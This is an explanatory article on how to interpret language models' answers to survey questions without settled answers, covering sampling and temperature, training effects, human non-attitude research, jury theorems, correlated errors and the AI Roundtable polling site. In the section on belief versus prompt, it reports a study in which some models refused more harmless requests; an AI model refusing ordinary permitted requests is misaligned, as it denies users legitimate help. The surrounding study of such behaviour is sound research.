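# How to interpret language models' survey answers on questions without settled answers

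## What a poll of language models measures

A poll of language models puts the same question to one or more of the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and counts or averages their answers. Most of the questionnaires come from social science and were written for people. *The Economist*, for example, gave 25 leading models the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire on social and cultural values (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, 2026).

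A poll of language models records how particular models responded to a particular prompt. If the question has a known answer, the responses can be scored as a test. An unsettled question has no agreed correct answer to score them against, so it takes further work to find out whether the poll measures anything more than those responses.

### From question to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is finished.

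Multiple-choice questions make this easy to see, because the answer is a single letter. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, give the example of a question about how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. They put it to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, with a prompt that cast the model as a Democrat. The logarithms of the probabilities were −0.6 for "a great deal", −0.8 for "a fair amount", −13.4 for "not too much" and −14.8 for "not at all". Exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum gives

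P("a great deal") = e^−0.6 / (e^−0.6 + e^−0.8 + e^−13.4 + e^−14.8) ≈ 0.55

and about 0.45 for "a fair amount". The other two options share roughly two chances in a million.

Poll results also depend on a setting called temperature, the number by which the logarithms are divided before this calculation. At a temperature of 1, about 55 of every 100 repeats (fresh runs of the same question under the same settings) come out as "a great deal". At 0.5, about 60 do. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so all 100 repeats agree. A pollster using a temperature of zero would therefore report unanimity, even though the model is the same and its probabilities are close to an even split.

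Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, which adds another source of variation because the probabilities for the final letter depend on the reasoning that was sampled. In *Think Again!*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) put questions on 20 subjective topics to ten models, five times each, at the models' default settings. They scored reliability as 1 minus the average gap between pairs of answers, with the widest possible gap between agreeing and disagreeing counted as 1. The models scored between 0.89 and 0.99 when they answered directly. Instructing them to reason first lowered the score for nine of the ten, usually by only a few hundredths.

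The probabilities come from training. Developers first train a model to predict a very large body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, they train it further on example conversations and on ratings of its replies, which gives the model its assistant behaviour and its habits on contested topics. Some of those habits are deliberate. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, explains in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that it rewards the model for replies that come close to a set of written traits. One trait, about abortion, gun control and similar subjects, includes the sentence "I don’t think it’s my place to offer an opinion".

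A system prompt, the block of instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts, can push in the same direction or in another. Anthropic uses one in its chat service to tell the model to be even-handed. Businesses and researchers who reach the model through its programming interface can write their own or leave it out, and Anthropic found that system prompts can appreciably change how even-handed a model is. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to behave, lists balanced treatment of controversial topics among the defaults that a business can switch off. Pollsters usually send no system prompt, and under the constitution Claude should then assume that it is probably dealing with a developer or a tester. Leaving out the system prompt therefore also affects how Claude is expected to behave, and its answers may differ from those that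 the public gets in the app.

OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The version that OpenAI announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) ranks the company's instructions above developers' and developers' above users', and makes objectivity the default. But written policy is only a partial guide to how models answer. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models on 2,360 prompts built from the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and used language models to judge the responses. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the rules 79% of the time on average, and less often for some rules that are relevant here, such as the one against political manipulation.

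### Why a question can lack a settled answer

The answers to some questions depend on values. In their questionnaire, Kour and colleagues ask whether surrogate mothers should have the right to change their minds and keep the child. Two people could agree on every fact about surrogacy and still answer differently.

Experts disagree about other questions that do have an answer, or will have one, such as whether advanced AI threatens human existence. Santurkar and colleagues mention that early Anthropic models answered that it does not. Unlike a reply about surrogacy, that answer is right or wrong, and events could show which, but until then a pollster cannot score it.

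Underspecified questions leave out facts that the answer depends on. Lopez-Sola and colleagues use the example of a user asking whether to give another chance to someone who treated them unfairly to illustrate how two models with different assumptions about human nature might give different advice. That could happen, but a sensible adviser would first want to know what the person did and whether they had done it before. Two models that disagree on the bare question may just be assuming different facts, and might agree if the question supplied them.

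Real survey items often mix these. The gun question above contains both a causal claim that criminologists can study and the phrase "a great deal", which has no fixed threshold. None of them is like a factual question such as the boiling point of water at sea level, which has an answer key, so a researcher can check how often the majority of models is right.

Developers' policies also treat these kinds of question differently. In its constitution, Anthropic asks its models for factual accuracy throughout, and for several perspectives where it sees no "empirical or moral consensus", which covers both value questions and disputes among experts. For questions with missing details, OpenAI's first Model Spec, published in 2024, listed asking clarifying questions as a default behaviour. A forced-choice poll, which requires a substantive option and allows no neutral answer, rules out the replies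 that the developers trained their models to give.

Neutral answers and refusals also need separate counts, because "it depends" is an answer to the question, while a refusal means the model declined to answer it or to use the format. Kour and colleagues count the two separately when they measure reliability, but merge them when they measure how strong a model's stances are. A model that refuses every question therefore gets the same strength score as one that always picks the midpoint.

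### Belief, prompt or training

Suppose a model answers that surrogates should have this right. On the most ambitious reading, the answer expresses a belief in a functional sense. Lopez-Sola and colleagues say a model believes something if treating the model as having that belief helps to explain and predict its behaviour. This does not imply consciousness or inner conviction, but it does require the survey answer to reflect a wider pattern in the model's behaviour. The model should give the same answer under other wordings and response formats, answer related questions compatibly, and lean the same way in its advice and writing. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) openly makes a similar assumption, that a forced choice captures some of a model's general behaviour, and acknowledges critics who think such choices are not worth analysing at all.

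A more modest reading is that the answer reflects a disposition tied to one prompt, so the model gives it reliably only when asked in that way. Answers that stay the same across repeats but change across framings would support this reading, and some models' answers change considerably with framing. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports how consistent answers to support-or-oppose questions are across prompts, using Cohen's kappa, where 1 means identical answers and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. GPT-4o averaged 0.96 under small rewordings and 0.82 under a framing labelled "As LLM". The figures were 0.80 and 0.55 for GPT-5.4, and 0.69 and 0.31 for the open model GPT-OSS 120B. Anyone reporting GPT-OSS 120B's "view" would have to say which framing produced it.

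The same models' answers can look like beliefs on one survey and like dispositions that depend on the prompt on another. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave eight models two surveys, ten times each. The first has 18 items on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, and the second has 42 forced-choice questions on matters such as human nature, truth and morality. Answers to the first survey varied little between repeats. One-sentence identities in the system prompt, such as "You are a tax accountant", barely changed those answers but shifted many positions on the second survey. However, long conversations between two copies of a model, placed before the questions, moved the scores on both surveys, so answers to the first also depend on context. There is also little evidence that the answers predict behaviour. In an exploratory analysis, shifts towards a relative moral standard correlated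 with safer replies to harmful requests (0.66), but also with more refusals of harmless ones (0.53), so a general readiness to refuse may explain part of the link.

Consistency across related questions is weaker evidence of belief than it seems. Kour and colleagues found that the models they tested took strong, consistent positions on women's rights and the environment, but strong, contradictory ones on free speech. Across all topics, models with stronger stances were less consistent, with a correlation of about −0.9. This is partly because the consistency score falls as a model's answers on a topic spread out, so a model that always picks the midpoint gets a perfect score without taking any position.

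The remaining interpretation is that a model's answer comes from its training text or company policy. Santurkar and colleagues tend toward this view. They use "LM opinions" as shorthand and hold that models reflect the opinions of the people involved in making them. Evidence that answers change when training changes would support this interpretation. They found that base models came closest to the views of people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while the OpenAI models trained on human feedback came closest to those of liberal, educated and well-off people, a profile that resembles the raters OpenAI had hired. This suggests that the raters influenced the answers, but nobody changed the raters to test it. Lopez-Sola and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, between Llama 3.1 70B before and after post-training. The base model scored within the human range on whether the world is good,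 safe and alive, and the post-trained version scored below that range on all three. But this is a single pair of models, and the comparison cannot show which part of post-training caused the change.

These readings can all be true of the same answer. Calling an answer a trace of training is a claim about where it came from, while the other two readings concern how broadly it applies. An origin in training doesn't rule them out, since people also hold beliefs they got from their upbringing. The origin matters most when someone cites the answer as a verdict on the question. If a developer has rewarded balanced replies on abortion, a balanced reply is evidence that the training worked, and the model would probably have given much the same reply even if one side had far better arguments.

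### Non-attitudes in human surveys

Survey researchers have had a similar problem with people. In 1964 the American political scientist Philip Converse reported on voters who had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 65% took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. Converse proposed that some people had fixed opinions and others answered more or less at random. If a share s has a fixed opinion and everyone else flips a coin, the share on the same side twice is s + (1 − s)/2. Setting this to 0.65 gives s = 0.30, so fewer than a third of respondents would have had a fixed opinion.

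The pattern over time supported this. Answers from 1956 predicted those from 1960 about as well as answers from 1958 did, which is hard to explain if people were gradually changing their minds. The two-group model fitted almost perfectly on one question, about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power, and less well on the others. People who had shown a prior interest in an issue gave much steadier answers to the same questions, which Converse cited against the objection that the questions were badly written.

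Random answers became known as non-attitudes. People with no stable view give them because an interviewer asked. The psychologist Jon Krosnick later described a mechanism, satisficing. Answering a question well takes effort, and respondents who lack the ability or motivation settle for something good enough, such as choosing the first acceptable option or agreeing with the statement. Some also answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

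One remedy is to let people say that they have no opinion. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser studied the effect of this in their 1981 book of experiments on question wording. A 1974 American survey asked whether the courts treat criminals too harshly or not harshly enough. On the standard form, 7% of respondents said that they did not know. On a form that explicitly offered that answer, 29% chose it. Among those who gave a substantive answer, 84% chose "not harshly enough" on the first form and 85% on the second. So, at least on this question, the standard form overstated how many people had a view but hardly changed the balance of opinion.

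Part of this applies to models. A model that has to answer with a letter will give one whether or not an opinion lies behind it, and *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) adapted the no-opinion experiment to models by adding "Don't know" to the options. Non-attitudes may also enter earlier, through the people whose ratings guide post-training. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies Converse's argument to these raters and concludes that some ratings reflect weak or absent preferences. A model could then consistently give an answer that originated in a rater's guess.

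The analogy is weaker for how people and models arrive at an answer. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, describe a person interpreting the question, retrieving relevant beliefs and feelings, forming a judgement from them and choosing a response. A survey of a model shows only the last step. Models also don't get tired or bored, so much of Krosnick's account of satisficing doesn't apply to them, even if the effect of option order on their answers can resemble it. And because models share training data and methods, eight of them provide less information than eight independent respondents.

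Models are much easier than people to question repeatedly. Converse had to wait two years between interviews, and in that time people could remember their answers or really change their minds. A pollster can ask a model the same question a thousand times in an afternoon, and each new session has no record of the earlier ones if any memory feature is off. A few repeats are not enough, because a respondent who picks between two options by coin flip will give the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time, and five times in a row one time in sixteen.

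Giving the same answer every time a question is repeated also means less for a model than for a person. Setting the temperature to zero produces this consistency, and post-training can too. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on one option for most questions. A closer counterpart to Converse's wavering voter is a model that changes its answer when the question is reworded without changing its meaning.

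### OpinionQA and the comparison with a population

Santurkar and colleagues did much to bring public opinion polls to language models. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's American surveys, along with the human respondents' answers. They compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now long out of date, with those of the American public as a whole and of 60 groups within it.

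The researchers compared each model's probabilities over the answer options with the distribution of human answers. The distance between the two, W, is the average number of steps along the scale that probability would have to move to turn one into the other. Alignment is the average of 1 − W/(N − 1) over all questions, where N is the number of options. If everyone in the public answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale and the model always answers "a fair amount", the distance is one step and the alignment is two thirds. If the model always answers "not at all", the alignment is zero. On this measure, each of the 60 groups was closer to the general public than any model was, and most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change.

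Measuring how closely a model's answers match a public's is different from asking what the model's own answer is. It is closer in purpose to what *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, calls "silicon sampling", the use of models to simulate a population's opinions. If a public splits evenly between the two ends of a four-point scale, a model that always answers "a great deal" gets an alignment of 0.5. A model that answers "a great deal" half the time and "not at all" the other half gets a perfect 1. The second model represents the public better, but it does not show clearly where the model itself stands, as the first does. It shows only a within-model split, two opposite answers from one model to the same question.

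## What agreement or a split can tell in theory

The reasons behind models' answers determine what can be inferred from a poll of them, and the most important is how much the answers come from a common source. Inferring that the majority is right from a lopsided count, such as six to none, depends on those reasons, as does inferring that the question is close from an even count, such as three to three.

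### The Condorcet jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for trusting a majority. It makes three assumptions about a group voting on a question with two possible answers. One of the answers is correct. Each voter has the same probability, p, of picking it, and p is greater than one half. The voters are also independent, meaning that one voter's being right doesn't change the probability that another is. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. If p is 0.7, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three and 90% of the time in a group of nine.

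Some unsettled questions fail the first assumption, that there are facts about which answer is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls this the theorem's central philosophical commitment, and philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have such facts. Someone who thinks that a reply about surrogacy only expresses a preference cannot apply the theorem to it. Underspecified questions have a different problem, because the correct answer can depend on which facts a model assumes. Disputes among experts, such as whether advanced AI threatens human existence, do satisfy the assumption.

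But nobody can check the second assumption without a way to score the answers. If p is below one half, the theorem implies that a majority becomes less likely to be right as the panel grows. With p = 0.4, a majority of nine is right only 27% of the time. Good results on tests with answer keys are some reason to expect models to do better than chance on a disputed question, but not a strong one, because the evidence on such questions hasn't led experts to agree.

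A panel of models most clearly violates the assumption of independence. Pollsters usually question each model separately, which prevents direct influence, but voters' answers can also be correlated because the voters share evidence, concepts or methods. Language models learn from overlapping text, and their developers use similar post-training. *Bridging Dependence* (2026), a comparison of mathematical models of dependent voting, notes that correlated errors can reduce or reverse a majority's advantage.

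*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that as such a jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If the evidence misleads in one case in five, no number of jurors can do better than 80%. Training text plays a similar role for language models. If the text has a slant on some question, adding more models that learned from it will not correct the slant.

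### The effective number of models

Correlation also reduces how much information a panel provides, and there is a simple formula for this. Score each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0. Suppose that every one of n models has answers with the same variance, v, and that the average correlation between two models is r. The variance of the panel's average answer is then

(1/n²) × [nv + n(n − 1)rv] = (v/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

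The term nv comes from the models' own variances, and the other term from the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of models. With m independent models, the variance of the average would be v/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives

effective number of models = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For six models with r = 0.6, this is 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.6) = 6/4 = 1.5, so the six models estimate the average about as precisely as 1.5 independent ones would. Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps. Sixty would be equivalent to 1.65 independent models, and the number can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.67 here.

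The formula requires a value for r, which can't be calculated from a single question. If all six models answer "yes", for example, their answers don't vary, so a correlation can't be calculated. Researchers therefore estimate r over a large set of questions, and anyone who applies that estimate to a new question assumes that the new question resembles that set.

An average correlation also doesn't determine how often a whole panel agrees. Take three models that each say "yes" to half of all questions, with no correlation between any two of them. If they are fully independent, all three say "yes" to one question in eight. But suppose instead that all three say "yes" to a quarter of the questions, and each model alone says "yes" to a different quarter. Every pair is still uncorrelated, and the effective number is still three, but unanimous "yes" answers are now twice as common. Chen (2026),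 in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that average correlation doesn't determine how often models all make errors together either. On a set of competition mathematics problems, 67 models all failed on 5.2% of the problems, compared with 2.1% in a statistical model fitted to their average pairwise correlation. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Correlations on questions with known answers

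The largest study of correlated errors is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). The study used models' answers to multiple-choice questions from public leaderboards, and measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

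This measure leaves out questions that the models got right, so it can't be put straight into the formula for the effective number. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a measure that can. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective models. At that correlation, adding more models would never raise the number above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

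Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the temperature had almost no effect on this number. Asking the models to reason first lowered it to 1.94. Using models from different developers did not raise it either. Keeping only the best model from each developer gave 1.93, and in each of the three most correlated pairs, the two models came from different developers. For comparison, Kohli estimated that ten human answers were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones across three datasets, treating the annotators as interchangeable.

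In later work with 32 models, *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found a similar result, between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes on the same kinds of task. They also showed that the number depends on the panel's purpose. When the aim was to reproduce how 100 people had divided over each item, and not just to match the majority, the 32 models did as well as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly drawn human answers.

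Choosing models from different families might seem an obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why it may achieve little. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With both rates at 20%, cutting the correlation r from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share that both models accept only from 9.8% to 8.2%. The measured correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs across families, using classifiers that read the truth of a claim from a model's internal activity. The measured share that both accepted fell from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. For the models' written answers, after a correction for their tendency to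 say "yes", up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

### What carries over to unsettled questions

The arithmetic also applies to questions without known answers, and so does the main reason for the correlations, since a model's training is the same for both kinds of question. The measured values are harder to transfer because they compare models' errors, and without an answer key a pollster can only correlate the answers themselves. Two models may both say that slavery was wrong simply because the question is easy, and a questionnaire full of such questions would produce a high correlation with no fault in either model.

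Some studies have measured agreement on questions with no correct answer. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, asked 18 models to pick the most important sentences in 120 web documents. They compared the picks with passages that readers had highlighted for their own purposes. In a typical document of 70 sentences, with 14 picked by each reader or model, two readers had about 4 in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had nearly 9. Much of this overlap comes from a shared preference for certain positions in the text. With that effect removed, the typical pair of models still agreed 2.3 times as much as two readers did, and pairs of models from 2026 agreed about three times as much as pairs from 2024. However, the readers had not been asked to look for important sentences, so their task may have been more varied than the models'.

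On questions about values, the correlations look higher still. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten American and Chinese models multiple-choice questions about 3,000 real dilemmas from Reddit, with options that stood for different values such as security or achievement. They counted how often each model chose each of ten values. The resulting profiles correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models, while correlations between pairs of 47 people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. However, 0.99 is not the r in the formula, because two models can choose security equally often and still choose it in different dilemmas. The models' profiles also averaged over thousands of answers, whereas each person answered only about 110 questions, so chance alone would make the human profiles look less alike. The average human profile correlated at 0.99 with the models', so the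 models may have converged on an ordering of values that is common among people.

Kim and colleagues studied a case in between, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They subtracted a human rating from each model's rating, and the resulting differences had an average correlation of about 0.65 between models from different companies. Part of this correlation must come from the human ratings, because an unusually harsh human score raises the difference for every model.

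Together these results make it likely that models are substantially correlated on unsettled questions too. But they don't measure r for a poll about surrogacy or AI risk, where it could be higher or lower than on tests. Similar post-training on contested topics would raise it, and differences between company policies would lower it.

Gorbett and colleagues detect shared errors without an answer key by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models accept both claims, each model has made an error. A pollster can do the same with a contested statement and its negation. A model that agrees with both has not taken a position, so its answers should not count towards a consensus. The check misses models that consistently give the wrong answer, and such answers made up a large part of the shared errors in the original study.

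### How much unanimity is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a unanimous poll should change someone's mind. Suppose, in an invented example, that you start with a probability of 0.5 that "yes" is the better-supported answer to a question, and then all six models say "yes". If the models are independent and each picks the better-supported answer 70% of the time, all six say "yes" with probability 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.118 when "yes" is better supported, and 0.3⁶ ≈ 0.0007 when "no" is. The first is about 161 times the second, so the probability that "yes" is better supported rises to about 161/162, or 99.4%.

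Now suppose that the six developers have all rewarded similar replies on this topic. Good reasons for "yes" would lead all six models to say "yes" 90% of the time, but because of their training they would also do so 75% of the time if the better reasons favoured "no". Then

P("yes" is better supported | all say "yes") = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.75) ≈ 0.55.

Six models' unanimous answer has raised your confidence from 50% to 55%, while a single independent model that is right 70% of the time would have raised it to 70%.

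In this example, a dissenting answer would be more informative than the consensus. At least one model on the panel answers "no" 10% of the time if "yes" is better supported and 25% of the time if "no" is. Learning only that at least one had done so would lower the probability of "yes" from 50% to 29%.

This reasoning depends on the 75%, which no poll can measure directly, though related evidence can give a rough idea of it. If base models divide on a question and their post-trained versions all agree, post-training is probably producing the agreement, and the figure should be high. For questions with answer keys, we can calculate how much unanimity raises the odds that the majority is right. Kohli's panel was right on 72% of the sentence pairs overall and on 90.9% of those where it was unanimous, so unanimity raised the odds from about 2.6 to 1 to 10 to 1. That is useful evidence, but independent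 voters of the same quality would have been right on about 99.98% of the pairs where they were unanimous.

### Two ways to divide three to three

Suppose six models divide evenly on a yes/no question. It may be that none of them has a stable answer and each is in effect flipping a coin. There are then 2⁶ = 64 equally likely sequences of answers, and 20 of them contain exactly three "yes" answers, so six such models divide 3–3 in 31% of polls. The other 69% of polls produce a majority with no opinion behind it. Counting both directions, 47% of polls split 4–2, 19% split 5–1, and about 3% are unanimous.

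Another possibility is that three models always say "yes" and three always say "no", so the panel splits 3 to 3 in every poll. A single even split isn't enough to distinguish this firm panel from the coin-flippers, because the firm panel is only 3.2 times as likely to produce it.

Asking again quickly separates firm models from coin-flippers, as long as the pollster records each model's answers. Firm models all repeat their first answers, while the chance that six coin-flippers all do so is 1 in 64. Real models often fall between these extremes, for example by saying "yes" 80% of the time, and measuring that rate takes more repeats. The repeats also need a temperature above zero.

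Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows how stable its answer is, but adds little evidence about whether the answer is right. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) had 15 fairly small models answer estimation questions hundreds of times each, using questions whose answers can be off by orders of magnitude. Most of a model's error on a question was the same in every repeat, so thirty answers from one model were worth only 1.10 independent answers. Thirty answers from different models were worth 1.65. When copies of a model could see each other's answers and revise their own, the spread within a team fell by 93%, but the error they shared barely changed. Models that discuss a question can therefore end up agreeing much more closely without getting any closer to the truth.

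Older models show the same problem on multiple-choice tests. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed sets of 50 repeated runs on graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the sets, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those sets. A smaller version of the model was less consistent but about as accurate.

### Separating models, wordings and repeats

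Polls that use several wordings as well as several repeats can divide the variation in answers by source. For one question, write the answer of model m to wording w on repeat k as

answer = overall average + effect of m + effect of w + effect of m and w together + remainder,

where only the remainder changes from one repeat to the next. If these effects are independent of each other, their variances add up:

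total variance = V(model) + V(wording) + V(model × wording) + V(repeat).

V(model) corresponds to a between-model split. A within-model split can come from any of the other three parts. The table applies this to four invented panels of six models, each asked the question in two wordings, A and B. In every panel, half of all answers are "yes", so the total variance is 0.25.

| Panel | Model | Wording | Model × wording | Repeat |
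|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three always say "yes", three always say "no" | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All say "yes" to A and "no" to B | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Three say "yes" only to A, three only to B | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| All flip a coin every time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

If the panel in the third row is asked only with wording A, its answers look exactly like those of the panel in the first row. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on this kind of analysis, likewise notes that consistency in language models' ratings across repeats with one prompt and one model is evidence only about that prompt and that model.

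The decomposition also helps in deciding where to spend effort. With M models, W wordings and K repeats of each combination, the variance of the overall average is

V(model)/M + V(wording)/W + V(model × wording)/(MW) + V(repeat)/(MWK).

Suppose the four parts are 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.07. Asking six models once with one wording gives a standard error of 0.30. Asking each model 100 times with the same wording reduces it only to 0.28, because repeats shrink only the last term. Asking each model once with each of five wordings reduces it to 0.17.

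In practice, the model part can be large. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had seven models score the same texts and attributed 33.4% of the variance to some models scoring consistently higher than others. Another 32.2% was specific to particular combinations of model and text, which left about a third for real differences between the texts.

Dividing V(model) by M treats the six models as a random sample from a larger population, but pollsters rarely choose models that way. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) instead treats the model as a fixed choice, like the temperature, and recommends reporting how the result changes with it. This approach suits most polls of models better because readers usually want to know about the particular models named.

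No version of this analysis can detect a slant that all the models share, because such a slant moves the overall average without changing any of the variances. If training has led all six models to say "yes" every time, all four parts are zero, just as they would be if "yes" were obviously right.

### When agreement or a stable split is informative

Agreement between models can be good evidence that an answer is correct when there are many possible wrong answers. Liu (2026) tested this on mathematics and science problems in *LLMs as a Jury*. On 30 competition problems, one model's most frequent answer was right 37% of the time, while the most common answer among different models was right 57% of the time. Models that made mistakes usually made different ones, which helped the correct answer get the most votes. The whole panel never agreed on the same wrong answer to those problems, but it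 did on 3% of a set of graduate science questions and on 14% of a general test with ten options per question.

A yes/no poll removes this advantage, because all the models that are wrong give the same answer. Four independent models that are each wrong 40% of the time will all be wrong on 2.6% of questions, and on a yes/no question they then agree unanimously. If there are many possible wrong answers, and a model that errs has a one in five chance of making the most common mistake, all four make it together about once in 24,000 questions. Free-text answers to an unsettled question could restore some of the advantage, but only if the models are choosing among many positions rather than two.

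Agreement among models has often been a useful sign of accuracy on questions whose answers people can check. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven models judged whether replies matched a reference answer. Their majority verdict agreed with human annotators 99.1% of the time when the models were unanimous and 94.8% when they were not. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) put 169 radiology questions to 34 models and found a rank correlation of 0.88 between the size of the majority and how robustly the models were correct. But letting the models look up information increased their agreement on a wrong answer for 11 of the questions.

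These results support trusting agreement in areas where someone has already tested the panel. On most unsettled questions no such test is available, but models can give reasons, and a reader can check whether the factual claims are true and whether the conclusion follows. If the argument holds up, it would be just as good coming from one model, so the number of models that endorse it adds little, except as a hint that the argument is worth reading.

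Agreement would be more informative if the models were trained in varied ways, as the jury theorem suggests, but Kohli's results show that coming from different companies is not enough to establish this. Disagreement on related questions is a better sign, because a general tendency to answer alike would not easily explain why the models agree on this one. Agreement is also more informative when it goes against the models' training. If developers reward neutral replies on a topic and the models still take the same side when a neutral answer is available, their training is a weaker explanation for the agreement.

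Correlation between models' answers is not a problem for someone who wants to know what users will hear. If the most popular assistants all recommend the same side of a dispute, most people who ask will get that recommendation, whether it came from good reasons or from a habit picked up in training. For this purpose, the count of models on each side is useful as a fact about the products, provided that the pollster asked the way users do.

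When three models keep answering "yes" and three keep answering "no" across repeats, wordings and formats, whatever training they share has not fixed the answer, and users will get different advice depending on which product they choose. An even split doesn't show that the arguments are evenly balanced, because the count depends on which models are surveyed. Adding two more models from a company on the "yes" side would turn 3–3 into 5–3. The split may come from company policies, or the models may fill in missing facts differently. A pollster can test the second explanation by stating the facts and asking again.

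## Surveys of many models on contested questions

AI Roundtable is a website where anyone can put a question to a panel of language models. Its operator, Opper, sells access to many companies' models through one interface. Users write the question and the answer options, and choose the panel from more than 200 models. In a Poll, each model votes once and gives its reasons, without a system prompt or access to the other votes. In a Debate, if the models disagree, they go to a second round, where each sees the others' names, votes and reasoning and can change its vote.

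By 19 November 2026, users had run about 32,000 public sessions. Opper's *AI Roundtable stats* (2026) gives these outcomes for the completed ones:

| Outcome | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| All models chose the same option | 36% |
| One option got more than two thirds of the votes, but not all | 19% |
| One option got more than half, up to two thirds | 10% |
| No option got more than half | 35% |

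Opper adds the first three rows together and reports agreement in 65% of sessions.

### What counts as agreement on AI Roundtable

In *About the AI Roundtable*, Felix Wunderlich, who helped build the site, calls agreement among five frontier models "a stronger signal than any single answer". Many users probably read the results the same way. But Opper notes that the questions have no correct answer on record, so the site's data can't show whether unanimous panels are right more often than single models. Five models with similar training may also add little to the answer of one.

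The site grew out of a question with a right answer. In early February, people were asking chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but Wunderlich recalls that most of the replies people shared recommended walking. A majority vote among those replies would have been wrong, and on a question without a settled answer, nobody could have detected such a mistake from the votes.

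Opper also ranks models by "win rate", the share of sessions in which a model's final vote matches the option the panel settled on. GPT-5.6 Sol comes first with 89%. Opper says this measures agreement with the group, not who was right. Win rate also overstates how much a model agrees with the others, because its own vote helps decide which option wins. If five models all flipped coins between two options, each would vote for the winning option 69% of the time on average.

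Panel size also affects the results. If every model independently had an 80% chance of choosing the same one of two options, a panel of three would be unanimous in 52% of sessions and a panel of six in 26%. With two options, an odd number of votes always produces a majority, while an even number can split equally. Sessions without a majority therefore come from even-sized panels, missing votes or questions with three or more options. If more users had picked five models instead of six, the 35% would probably have been lower without any model changing its answers.

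Debates raise the share of unanimous sessions, because Opper records the votes from the final round and only panels that disagree get a second one. Opper counts a panel that moves from 3–3 to 6–0 the same as one whose models agreed from the start. Models often change their votes. Opper credits Claude Opus 4.7 alone with causing 2,984 changes, based on how often models that switched named it as the reason. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that copies of a model can converge through discussion without becoming more accurate, so the first-round votes would be a better guide to how far the models agreed independently.

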